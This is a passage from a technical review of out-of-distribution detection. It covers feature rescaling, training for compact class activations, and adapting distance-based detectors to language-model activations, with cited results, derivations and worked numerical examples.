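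### Adjusting length instead of removing it

The same paper generalises division by length with an exponent β:

$$\phi_\beta(h) = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert^{\beta}}$$

The new length is $\lVert h\rVert^{1-\beta}$. For two vectors with original lengths 5 and 15, the ratio of the new lengths is 3 with β = 0, about 1.7 with β = 0.5, 1 with β = 1, and 9 with β = −1. The best β varied widely between networks and between OOD collections.

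To choose β without OOD data, Janiak and colleagues compute *m*|*s*| for values from −2 to 2 on held-out training images. They average the results at the two ends of the range and pick the interior β whose result is farthest from that average. These are average FPR95 values in percent for some of the networks:

| Network | β = 0 | β = 1 | Chosen β | Relative distance, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
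| ViT-B, augreg | 35.7 | 38.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B, tuned on ImageNet-12K, then 1K | 33.5 | 27.8 | 26.4 | 32.5 |
| EVA02-L | 37.0 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| EVA02-B, not tuned on ImageNet-1K | 56.5 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 36.7 |
| Average of 21 networks | 40.4 | 37.6 | 37.2 | 38.3 |

The rule for choosing β correctly rescales the augreg network very little, but it does worse on EVA02-L than either fixed choice. It beats both fixed choices on ten of the 21 networks. Most of the average gain comes from dividing by length, and choosing β adds only 0.4 points, or 0.2 for the relative distance.

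### The spread of distances over classes

The detectors so far use only the distance to the nearest class mean. *MahaVar*, by Kim and Yoon, also uses the distances to the others. These distances vary more for ordinary inputs, which are usually close to one class mean and far from the rest, than for OOD inputs, which tend to be fairly far from every class. The anomaly score is the smallest squared distance after division by length, minus a constant α times the variance of the squared distances over the classes.

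Kim and Yoon justify the variance term with neural collapse, using ordinary distances for simplicity. Suppose that the class means are equally spaced, have length *R* and average to zero, and that the activation vector has length one. Its squared distance to class *c* is 1 + *R*² − 2$s_c$, where $s_c$ is its inner product with that class mean. The variance over classes is then four times the variance of $s_c$, and equal spacing turns this into

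$$\mathrm{Var}_c = \frac{4R^2\rho}{C-1}$$

where ρ is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the span of the class means. This is the square of the NECO ratio for that subspace. Under ideal collapse, the term therefore measures how much of the vector lies inside the class subspace, and does not depend on whether the vector is close to one class. With three class means at the corners of a triangle, a unit vector pointing at a corner has inner products of *R*, −*R*/2 and −*R*/2. One pointing midway between two corners has *R*/2, *R*/2 and −*R*. Both sets have the same variance, so only the nearest distance distinguishes the two vectors.

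This fits the finding that the two terms work best together. Averaged over three ImageNet networks, the variance alone had an AUROC of 59.9%, the nearest distance alone 87.8% and the combination 88.6%. Combining them improved on the distance alone by 1.2 points for a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer but only 0.3 for a ViT, whose 768 dimensions are too few for 1,000 equally spaced class means.

Kim and Yoon chose α separately for each network using OOD validation images. On the ResNet-50, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. A version that uses a ratio and has no α did about as well on that network, with a test AUROC of 88.4% compared with 88.2%.

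### From public checkpoints to a new network

A correlation across about 20 checkpoints is weak evidence that a rule will hold for a new network. The checkpoints are not independent, since many share an architecture, pretraining data or both. Janiak and colleagues could also choose among ten measures of a spectrum, each applicable to three covariance matrices, and two estimates of intrinsic dimension. These give hundreds of possible products, and with so few networks some would probably correlate well by chance. All the networks were transformers tested on ImageNet, so the correlation may not hold for other architectures or datasets. The collapse-based predictor of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier failed when they moved it from convolutional networks to transformers.

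The rule for choosing β is also hard to reconcile with the correlation behind it. Across networks, a lower *m*|*s*| goes with better detection, but the rule usually picks the β with the highest *m*|*s*| for a given network, because the product usually rises and then falls as β increases. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison across networks need not determine the best β within one. They suggest that variation in ordinary scores explains the discrepancy, but when they refitted their formula for that variation to each network, its median rank correlation with the measured variation was only 0.54.

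Doubts about dimension estimators weaken the explanation further. When β is not 1, the rescaling is reversible, and it stretches or shrinks distances by at most a fixed factor if vector lengths stay between fixed positive limits. By Schulte and Rügamer's theorem, it therefore cannot change the true intrinsic dimension, so any change in *m* along the curve must come from how the estimator responds to the spacing of neighbours at a finite scale. Schulte and Rügamer also found that such estimates rise and fall with the spread of variance across directions, so *m* and *s* may partly measure the same thing.

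A predictor can still be useful if it doesn't measure the quantity it is named after, but its value then depends on the measuring procedure. Someone applying it to a new network would need the same estimator, a similar number of images and the same number of neighbours. Janiak and colleagues report that their formula for score variation worked about equally well with 10 to 100 neighbours. This stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because changing the number of neighbours did not remove the bias in Schulte and Rügamer's simulations.

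Dividing by length has stronger support, because Müller and Hein changed the lengths directly and saw detection change as the explanation predicts. Their diagnosis is also easy to repeat on a new network by drawing artificial vectors from the fitted Gaussians and comparing their lengths with those of the real training vectors. If the real lengths vary much more, dividing by length will probably help. If the two sets of lengths match, as in the augreg transformers, the original vectors may work better.

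## Training for compact activations: effects on accuracy, detection and transfer

The detectors described so far rescale, project or reweight the activation vectors of a trained network. We can also train the network to produce compact activations, with each class confined to a small region or a few directions. This can leave empty space between the classes, where unusual inputs are easier to detect. But training can also pull unusual inputs into the same small regions as the classes, and then no detector that uses those activations can find them.

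### What compactness can gain

Zaeemzadeh, Bisagno and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Union of 1-Dimensional Subspaces*, argue for compactness with a bound on detection error. Suppose that the activation vectors of one ordinary class and of the OOD inputs are both Gaussian, and that both kinds of input are equally common. The best possible detector then errs on at most a share $\tfrac12 e^{-B}$ of inputs, where

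$$B = \tfrac18\,\Delta^{\top}\bar\Sigma^{-1}\Delta + \tfrac12\log\frac{\det\bar\Sigma}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_{\text{in}}\,\det\Sigma_{\text{out}}}}$$

Here Δ is the difference between the two means and $\bar\Sigma$ is the average of the two covariance matrices.

Suppose the ordinary and OOD vectors are two-dimensional and have the same mean. The OOD vectors have variance 1 along both axes, while the ordinary vectors have variance 1 along the first axis and ε² along the second, which gives $B = \tfrac12\log\frac{1+\epsilon^2}{2\epsilon}$. The bound on the error is 50% for ε = 1, 22% for ε = 0.1 and 7% for ε = 0.01. Squeezing the ordinary class onto a line therefore makes detection much easier, even though the means are identical.

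The example assumes that the OOD vectors stay where they are while the ordinary ones contract. In a real network, the same weights process both. If training shrank the second axis by a factor of ε for every input, both covariance matrices would shrink together and the bound would stay at 50%. Compactness helps only if training compresses ordinary inputs more than OOD ones. That can happen. Ben Ammar and colleagues found that OOD activations became more perpendicular to ordinary ones as training went on.

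### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network gives clearly different inputs the same activation vector, or nearly the same one. It is a separate phenomenon from neural collapse, which concerns training images gathering at their class means and leaves open where OOD inputs land. Feature collapse ruins detection when it puts an OOD input on top of an ordinary one. The proof takes two lines, with *h* for the network up to the chosen layer and *s* for any score:

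1. If $h(x) = h(x')$, then $s(h(x)) = s(h(x'))$, so no score can separate *x* from *x′*.
2. If *h* has the same distribution for OOD inputs as for ordinary ones, then so does *s*(*h*), and the AUROC is 50%.

The function *s* can be a density or a projection followed by a density. If a detector drops useful directions from a trained network's activation vector, we can recover them from the full vector. After feature collapse, the full vector doesn't contain the difference between the inputs either, although an earlier layer might. In Li and colleagues' three-class network, the dog images whose activation vectors fell among those of the cats come close to this case.

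### Fixing the length during training

A simple way to make classes compact is to divide each activation vector by its length before the final layer, both during and after training. Longer vectors then no longer increase the network's confidence, so training has to separate the classes by angle. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this on CIFAR-10. After 60 epochs, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance in a ResNet-18 was 0.17 with the division and 2.69 without it.

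They trained 15 networks per setting from different random weights, then fitted a Gaussian to each class and scored inputs by their density. These are the averages in percent, except for the last column:

| Network and training | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | Worst of 15, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 350 epochs | 93.5 | 87.5 | 91.5 | 87.7 |
| ResNet-18, 60 epochs | 89.8 | 82.4 | 91.2 | 84.8 |
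| ResNet-18, 60 epochs, fixed length | 92.7 | 88.1 | 93.8 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, 350 epochs | 93.9 | 87.1 | 95.5 | 90.3 |
| ResNet-50, 100 epochs | 91.6 | 83.7 | 94.4 | 86.9 |
| ResNet-50, 100 epochs, fixed length | 94.1 | 89.4 | 94.5 | 92.7 |

Fixing the length nearly matched or exceeded the results of long training in a fraction of the time. The most reliable benefit was less variation between networks, since the worst networks improved more than the average ones. The best networks did not always improve. The top ResNet-50 reached 98.7% on SVHN after 350 epochs of ordinary training, but 95.5% with fixed lengths.

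Haas and colleagues tested whether collapse itself causes the improvement by taking 15 ordinary ResNet-18 networks at epoch 50 and replacing the usual loss with one that directly rewards neural collapse. AUROC rose by an average of 3.8 points within two epochs, compared with 0.8 points in control networks that kept the usual loss. But nearly all the networks got worse again after about five epochs.

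In the version published in 2023, Haas and colleagues traced this decline by counting the OOD images that scored among the 10,000 most ordinary-looking images. The count fell at first, then rose by more than 500 within 20 epochs. They conclude that the network had begun to pull OOD images into the class means, which is called feature collapse. They inferred this indirectly, from the classes tightening while the errors increased.

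The same problem was much milder under the usual loss with fixed lengths, where extending training from 60 to 150 epochs added about 50 errors. At 350 epochs, accuracy was slightly higher than without fixed lengths, but detection was significantly worse. The network with the best validation accuracy can therefore be a worse detector. A follow-up, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2024), tests the method on five architectures and three training datasets and reports competitive detection on only some of the OOD collections.

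### Tight classes transfer poorly

Collapse removes information that other tasks may need, and neither accuracy nor AUROC measures this loss. For example, a dog classifier that gives every poodle the same activation vector loses the poodles' colour and pose. Transfer measures what information remains. To test it, we freeze the network and train a new classifier on its activations to recognise classes that were not in the network's training data.

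In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) measured how collapse relates to detection and transfer in networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Across the layers of a VGG17, stronger collapse was associated with lower detection error but higher transfer error. The variance ratio, which is lower when collapse is stronger, had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error. Layers also differ in depth, so these correlations do not isolate the effect of collapse.

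Harun and colleagues then built networks with a loose part and a tight part. The main network, or encoder, gets an additional loss that keeps its activations apart:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\min_{i\neq n}\lVert\bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert$$

The $\bar z_n$ are the activation vectors of a batch of *N* images, rescaled to length one. The loss grows without limit as two vectors merge, so complete collapse becomes infinitely expensive. After the encoder comes a projector, two layers whose frozen weights have the equally spaced geometry of neural collapse. Its output also has fixed length. The energy score served for detection, and the results are averages over eight OOD collections:

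| Network | Part | Variance ratio | FPR95 | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

In all three networks, the projector was better for detection and the encoder was better for transfer. Someone who needs both can use a different layer for each.

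The comparison with ordinary training is less clear because the ordinary networks' detection was close to chance. Their FPR95 was 94.9% for VGG17 and 97.4% for ResNet-18, while random scores would give 95%. The method improved on this, but an FPR95 of 65.1% is still high. Classification accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each network.

Several of the control experiments also suggest that the variance ratio is only part of the explanation:

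- With a one-layer projector, the VGG17 had slightly tighter classes than with two layers (0.375 compared with 0.393), yet its FPR95 was 87.4% instead of 65.1%.
- The ViT-Tiny detected OOD inputs better than its ordinary counterpart (83.2% compared with 90.2%), although its classes were looser.
- Much of the gain in transfer depends on how the encoder normalises its activations. Harun and colleagues replaced batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch, with group normalisation, which uses each image alone. When they kept batch normalisation in the VGG17, the error on new classes was 52.0%, worse than the 49.5% of the ordinary network.

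Batch normalisation also made the encoder's classes tighter. *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse* (Pan and Cao, 2026) likewise found stronger collapse with batch normalisation and suitable weight decay.

### One line per class

Zaeemzadeh and colleagues apply their argument by training the network so that each class's activations lie along a single line through the origin. They fix the final layer's weight vectors in perpendicular directions and compute class probabilities from the absolute cosine between the activation vector and each direction. The absolute value lets a class's activations lie on both sides of the origin. After training, the detector finds each class's main direction and measures the angle between a new activation vector and the nearest of these directions.

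The detector repeats this measurement 50 times with slightly different random weights, and flags an input if the angle almost never falls below a threshold. For a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with shrunken Tiny ImageNet images as OOD inputs, the AUROC values were:

| Training | One measurement | 50 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| One line per class, perpendicular | 95.9% | 98.5% |

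The lines alone added 0.7 points, and most of the gain appeared only with repeated measurements. The bound predicts a large benefit from compactness itself, so it explains this pattern poorly. Real classes also have some width around their lines, and a trained network doesn't scatter OOD vectors at random. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%.

A Mahalanobis detector still did better on every image test, but it was tuned on OOD examples, which Zaeemzadeh and colleagues did not use. The shrunken images may also contain artefacts like those that led researchers to drop shrunken LSUN from later benchmarks. On two collections of human-action videos, Zaeemzadeh and colleagues' method had AUROCs of 75.7% and 61.9%, compared with 66.0% and 59.7% for the softmax baseline.

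Newer methods also train on auxiliary OOD images. *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes networks to separate the activations of these images from those of ordinary ones. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) learns one subspace for ordinary images and another for auxiliary OOD images, then scores inputs by reconstruction error. Its training penalty for overlap between the subspaces is $\lVert U_{\text{in}}^{\top}U_{\text{aux}}\rVert_F^2$, where the columns of each matrix are perpendicular unit vectors that span the corresponding subspace. This is the sum of the squared inner products between the columns of $U_{\text{in}}$ and those of $U_{\text{aux}}$. For two lines at an angle θ, it equals cos²θ, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.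 As with choosing *k* on auxiliary data, the success of both methods depends on future OOD inputs resembling the auxiliary ones.

### A few entries per class

In *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023) compute each class's logit from only part of the activation vector. An ordinary logit multiplies each activation entry by the class's weight for that entry and sums all the products, whereas theirs sums only the *s* largest. With activations (3, 1, 2, 2) and weights (1, 2, −1, 0.5), the products are 3, 2, −2 and 1, so the ordinary logit is 4 and the logit with *s* = 2 is 5. The selected entries can differ between classes and images.

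After training, the detector uses the nearest-neighbour distance of Sun and colleagues. On a DenseNet of width 342 trained on CIFAR-100, keeping a quarter of the entries lowered the average FPR95 from 47.2% to 31.3%, while accuracy rose from 75.1% to 75.6%. More than two fifths of the total improvement across the six OOD collections came from LSUN, where the FPR95 fell from 66.1% to 24.4%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller and extended to near-OOD inputs, with the FPR95 for CIFAR-100 falling from 58.3% to 50.1%.

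The choice of entries affects detection. Random subsets gave an FPR95 of 42.2% on CIFAR-100, and the least relevant entries gave 64.0%. Keeping 5% of the entries also worked less well than keeping 25%.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the gain with a theorem in which the error of a nearest-neighbour density estimate grows with the dimension. The theorem gives only a lower limit on how well the estimated densities separate ordinary from OOD inputs, so a larger error weakens the guarantee but does not prove that detection gets worse. Their detector measures distances over all 342 entries, so the theorem can explain the gain only if training reduced the number of directions the activations effectively use. The detection results do not measure that number.

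*Pseudo-label Induced Subspace Representation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also uses training to improve nearest-neighbour detection. Its method generates labels from the activations during training and derives a subspace from those labels. This is meant to make the activations form clearer clusters.

### Label smoothing helps some scores and hurts others

Label smoothing trains a network towards slightly uncertain answers. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others. Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, expected this to draw ordinary inputs towards the training data faster than OOD inputs, which would make nearest-neighbour distances more informative. They averaged these distances over several layers of small networks:

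| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC without smoothing | AUROC with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST | 96.9% | 99.7% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 72.2% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.3% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 38.4% | 38.1% |

Smoothing usually helped detection, but it was not enough when SVHN digits were closer to the training images in a network's activation space than new CIFAR-10 images were. These networks were far smaller than a ResNet and were trained for only 10 or 20 epochs.

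*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found instead that smoothing improved accuracy but worsened detection at every strength tested, and that stronger smoothing did more damage. The proposed explanation is that smoothing trains the network to give less confident outputs for ordinary images, which is how we want it to treat OOD images. The two findings are compatible if smoothing makes activations more compact but confidence less informative. Harun and colleagues used smoothing in all their networks and detected OOD inputs from the logits, so smoothing may have contributed to their very weak baselines.

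### Trying to preserve distances

Instead of making classes tighter, we can try to prevent feature collapse directly by requiring that different inputs stay apart. The usual condition has two sides:

$$a\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \le b\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

When *a* is above zero, two different inputs cannot have the same activation vector. The upper limit prevents small changes to an image from causing large changes in its activations.

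Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, encourage this with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes *x* + *g*(*x*). Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, which limits how much the matrix can stretch any distance. If *g* stretches distances by at most a factor *c* below 1, the triangle inequality gives

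$$(1-c)\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\rVert \le (1+c)\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With *c* = 0.5 and eight blocks, as in ResNet-18, a distance could shrink to 0.4% of its original size or grow 26-fold. The guarantee also fails wherever the network reduces the dimension. No continuous function can map every point of a 3,072-dimensional cube to a different vector in 512 dimensions, so some images must share activations. Complete neural collapse also violates the lower limit, because it gives different images of one class the same vector. In addition, the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor measure of how similar their content is.

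In practice, Mukhoti and colleagues found that an ordinary softmax network with these two features, followed by a Gaussian density, beat two more complicated methods called DUQ and SNGP. That comparison does not show how much spectral normalisation contributes. Haas and colleagues tested it separately, with 15 ResNet-18 networks per setting, trained for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10. These are the average AUROC values in percent for SVHN:

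| Network | Neither | Spectral normalisation | Fixed length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 91.0 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| With leaky ReLU and average pooling | 88.9 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

Leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. Both changes in the second row are meant to make the network respond to more differences between images. Spectral normalisation added 1.3 and 2.3 points on its own, but almost nothing once the vectors had fixed length. Results varied enough between individual networks that even those gains may be partly due to chance. The test used short training and one far-OOD collection, so it provides little evidence about whether spectral normalisation prevents feature collapse for near-OOD inputs.

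### Interventions compared

The table gives results in percent before and after each intervention. Detection figures are AUROC unless marked FPR95, and transfer is the accuracy on new classes. The rows are not comparable because the networks, detectors and OOD collections differ. Harun and colleagues report one average over eight mixed collections, which appears under both near and far OOD. Their transfer result comes from the encoder and their detection result from the projector. For the one-line method, the far-OOD comparison is with the softmax baseline on shrunken LSUN. Empty cells mark combinations with no figure from these experiments.

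| Intervention | Accuracy | Near OOD | Far OOD | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length for 60 epochs, compared with 350 ordinary epochs (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | 93.5 → 92.7 | 87.5 → 88.1 | 91.5 → 93.8 | |
| Loose encoder and tight projector (VGG17, 100 ImageNet classes) | 87.8 → 87.4 | FPR95 94.9 → 65.1 (mixed) | FPR95 94.9 → 65.1 (mixed) | 50.5 → 58.2 |
| One line per class, 50 measurements (Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10) | 96.0 → 95.4 | 95.2 → 98.5 | 93.9 → 99.3 | |
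| A few entries per class (DenseNet, CIFAR-10) | | 87.9 → 89.8 | 96.4 → 97.2 | |
| A few entries per class (DenseNet, CIFAR-100) | 75.1 → 75.6 | | 85.3 → 90.8 | |
| Label smoothing with nearest neighbours (small network, CIFAR-10) | | 57.3 → 59.8 | 38.4 → 38.1 | |
| Spectral normalisation alone (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | 91.6 → 91.7 | | 91.0 → 92.3 | |

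## Applying the method to language models

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation vector for each token at every layer. Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 32 layers of width 4,096, produces 3,200 vectors for a text of 100 tokens. A detector has to turn these vectors into one score for the text. There are usually no classes, so the detector fits a single Gaussian, whereas an image detector would fit one per class.

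### Ordinary compared with what?

Language models train on so much text that almost any input resembles something in the training data. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) note in *AP-OOD* that the training distribution is also hard to define, because companies often keep the data secret and train in several phases. A practical detector therefore needs a reference set, such as the prompts that one application normally receives. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) then means different from the reference set, as in Saghir's *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026). For example, a recipe is OOD for a news summarizer even if the model was trained on thousands of recipes.

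Reference sets are much smaller than training sets, and language model activations have thousands of dimensions. With 5,000 prompts, one vector per prompt and 4,096 dimensions, the earlier inflation formula predicts that squared Mahalanobis distances will be 5.5 times too large for new ordinary prompts. Keeping only 100 dimensions reduces the error to 2%. Using one vector per token gives a larger sample, but reduces the error less than the formula predicts, because tokens from the same text are not independent.

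### A few enormous entries

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few activations can be 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama 2 7B, these massive activations appeared only in entries 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Newer models also have massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined six models, including QwQ-32B and Ministral 3 3B, and measured values of about 400 in Llama 3.2 1B.

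Mao and colleagues traced the large values to one early feed-forward layer, a part of the network that processes each token separately. In Llama 3.2 1B, entry 894 of that layer's input triggers them. It averaged 8.8 at the first token, while the other entries in their example were all below 2 in size. The layer multiplies two functions of its input, so when this entry has a large value *x*, the output is roughly *x*² times a fixed vector with a few dominant entries. Random inputs also produced massive activations when the researchers put the largest value in entry 894, but not when they put it in either of two other entries.

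Each later layer adds its output to the running vector, called the residual stream, so the large values persist until a layer cancels them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that in Qwen3 8B these values appear in layer 7 of 36 and disappear in the last two layers. A detector that reads a middle layer will therefore have them in its input.

Massive activations carry almost no information about the text. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B keeps nearly the same length and direction whatever the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting massive activations to zero badly damages a model, but replacing them with their averages over many inputs does little harm.

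### What one long vector does to PCA

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single very long vector must dominate the spectrum of a text's activations. The largest squared singular value is the largest sum of the token vectors' squared projections onto any one direction. Projecting onto the long vector's own direction gives a sum at least as large as that vector's squared length, which can exceed the total squared length of all the other tokens' vectors.

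PCA first subtracts the mean, but this barely helps. Suppose every text has 100 tokens, the first token always has the same vector of length 1,000, and the other 99 have vectors of length 10 that point evenly in all directions. The variance along the first token's direction is about 9,900, and the other tokens' variance adds up to only 99. A rule that keeps just enough directions to explain 95% of the variance would keep this one uninformative direction and discard the other 4,095.

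Shrinkage, which moves each variance towards the average, also distorts the distance. In this example, the average variance is 2.4, while the variance in an ordinary direction is 0.024. With α = 0.1, shrinkage makes the ordinary variances 11 times too large, so real deviations in those directions look less than a third of their true size. The full Mahalanobis distance is less affected if there is enough data to estimate every variance.

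Averaging the tokens' vectors creates another problem, because the leading principal component of the averages then measures little except how long the text is. The first token adds a vector of length 1,000 divided by the number of tokens, which is 20 for a text of 50 tokens and 10 for a text of 100. The other tokens' vectors largely cancel out, and together they add a vector of length about 1.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing the first feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token. The entropy of the spectrum, which is near zero when one direction dominates, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. A detector can omit the affected tokens without changing the model. Omitting only the first token is not always enough, because full stops and line breaks can also be affected, as in Llama 2 7B.

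### The remaining vectors fill most of the space

Language model activations are not especially low-dimensional once the longest vectors are removed. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million vectors from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and excluded those whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. The effective rank of the residual stream was about 90% of its width. They then kept only the leading directions and measured how well the model predicted text. Compared with removing the activations entirely, they needed to keep 96.9% of the directions, or about 3,970, to recover 99% of the lost performance.

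Variance can still be unevenly spread when the effective rank is 90%. Every singular value was above 1% of the largest, which allows variances to differ by a factor of up to 10,000. But the prediction test shows that the weaker directions affect the model's predictions. This fits the earlier argument about classes. Llama 3 chooses each next token from about 128,000 options, far more than the model's width, so the *C* − 1 rule sets no useful limit.

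The outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, were more compact. Their effective rank was about 60% of the width, and 39.1% of the directions were enough in the prediction test. Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 showed a similar contrast between attention outputs and the residual stream. All these figures come from broad collections of text, and activations from a single application's prompts may vary in far fewer directions.

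### How averaging hides an anomaly

In models like Llama, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector can therefore reflect the whole text, but the model uses it to predict what comes next, so it may depend heavily on how the text ends. Averaging all the tokens' vectors avoids this dependence but loses other information.

Hofmann and colleagues illustrate the information lost by averaging with two-token texts and a network of width 2. Every ordinary text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each entry. An unusual text has tokens near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no density fitted to the averages can separate them. The individual tokens are easy to tell apart because the unusual ones lie 1.41 from the centre along the direction (1, −1), which is 14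 times the standard deviation of ordinary tokens in that direction.

Averaging over a long text can also hide a single strange token. If one token deviates by 10 standard deviations, it shifts the average of 100 tokens by 0.1 standard deviations. If the tokens are independent, the standard deviation of the average is a tenth of a single token's, so the shift is one standard deviation of the average.

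One alternative is to score every token and keep the highest score. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does this with Mahalanobis distance for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In ordinary text, a longer input would have more chances to produce a high score, so the threshold would have to depend on length.

### Learning which tokens to weigh

Early text detectors adapted the Gaussian methods from image classification. Text classifiers have classes, as in Talur and colleagues' experiments with chatbot requests, but summarization and translation models do not. For these models, in 2023, Jie Ren and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each text, fitted one Gaussian to the averages and used the Mahalanobis distance. They also tested the relative distance, for which they fitted the second Gaussian to other text. They had seen a summarizer trained on BBC articles respond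 to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

AP-OOD, the detector of Hofmann and colleagues, replaces the average. It starts by splitting the Mahalanobis distance into one term per direction:

$$D^2 = \sum_j \left(w_j^{\top}\bar z - w_j^{\top}\mu\right)^2$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average token vector of the text and μ is the mean of these averages over the reference texts. If each $w_j$ is a principal component divided by its standard deviation, this is the familiar sum of $t_j^2/\lambda_j$. AP-OOD then gives every direction its own weighted average, in which token *s* with vector $z_s$ has the weight

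$$a_{js} = \frac{e^{\beta w_j^{\top}z_s}}{\sum_u e^{\beta w_j^{\top}z_u}}$$

Tokens whose activations point along $w_j$ get more weight. The method replaces μ with the same kind of weighted average over all tokens in the reference texts. With β = 0, all weights are equal, so the weighted average is the ordinary average.

In the two-token example with *w* = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tokens of an ordinary text have inner products of 2 and −2 with *w*. Their weights are therefore 98.2% and 1.8%, and the weighted average of the inner products is 1.93. The reference value is also about 1.93, so the squared distance is close to zero. Both tokens of the unusual text have inner products of zero, so its squared distance is 1.93², or 3.7.

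AP-OOD learns its directions by minimising the average squared distance of the reference texts minus the sum of $\log\lVert w_j\rVert^2$. Without the logarithmic term, training could make all distances zero by shrinking every $w_j$ to zero. The full method can also use several vectors per direction to compute the weights.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on three models. PEGASUS summarized BBC articles, with other news, Reddit posts and dialogues as OOD inputs. A smaller transformer translated English into French, with OOD inputs that included legal and medical texts and film subtitles. Pythia-160M, a small general language model, received clinical notes, company reports and social media posts, among others. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, served as a baseline. These are the average AUROC values in percent:

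| Model | Tokens | Perplexity | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | Input | | 80.4 | 88.4 | 98.9 |
| PEGASUS | Generated summary | 63.8 | 88.5 | 86.0 | 96.4 |
| Translation model | Input | | 71.0 | 71.0 | 74.8 |
| Translation model | Generated translation | 72.3 | 74.4 | 71.5 | 77.4 |
| Pythia-160M | Input | 77.6 | 65.3 | 67.8 | 86.7 |

On summarization, AP-OOD's gain was largest for the hardest inputs, articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where the AUROC rose from 69.0% with the Mahalanobis distance to 97.5% with AP-OOD. AP-OOD was less reliable in the other tests. Its FPR95 was 75% on translation inputs and 56% on Pythia-160M, so it still accepted more than half of the unusual texts in both cases.

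A control experiment supports the explanation. With β = 0 and the other settings unchanged, the AUROC on PEGASUS inputs was 84.1%, compared with 99.0% for β = 0.25. Hofmann and colleagues did not train AP-OOD on unusual texts in these tests, but they did use some OOD data, because they chose the method's settings by how well it detected general web text.

They also varied the number of directions while holding the total number of parameters fixed. The AUROC on PEGASUS inputs was 89.3% with one direction, 97.9% with 16, 99.1% with 512 and 98.6% with 1,024. A few learned directions therefore gave most of the detection performance. These results are a poor guide to the best *k* for PCA, because the learned directions are not principal components and configurations with fewer directions used more vectors for each.

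### Text length and tight clusters

Saghir tested distance scores on newer models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, and found that text length can make a detector look much better than it is. One score, based on how token vectors spread out and drift, separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 91.9%. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 53.0%.

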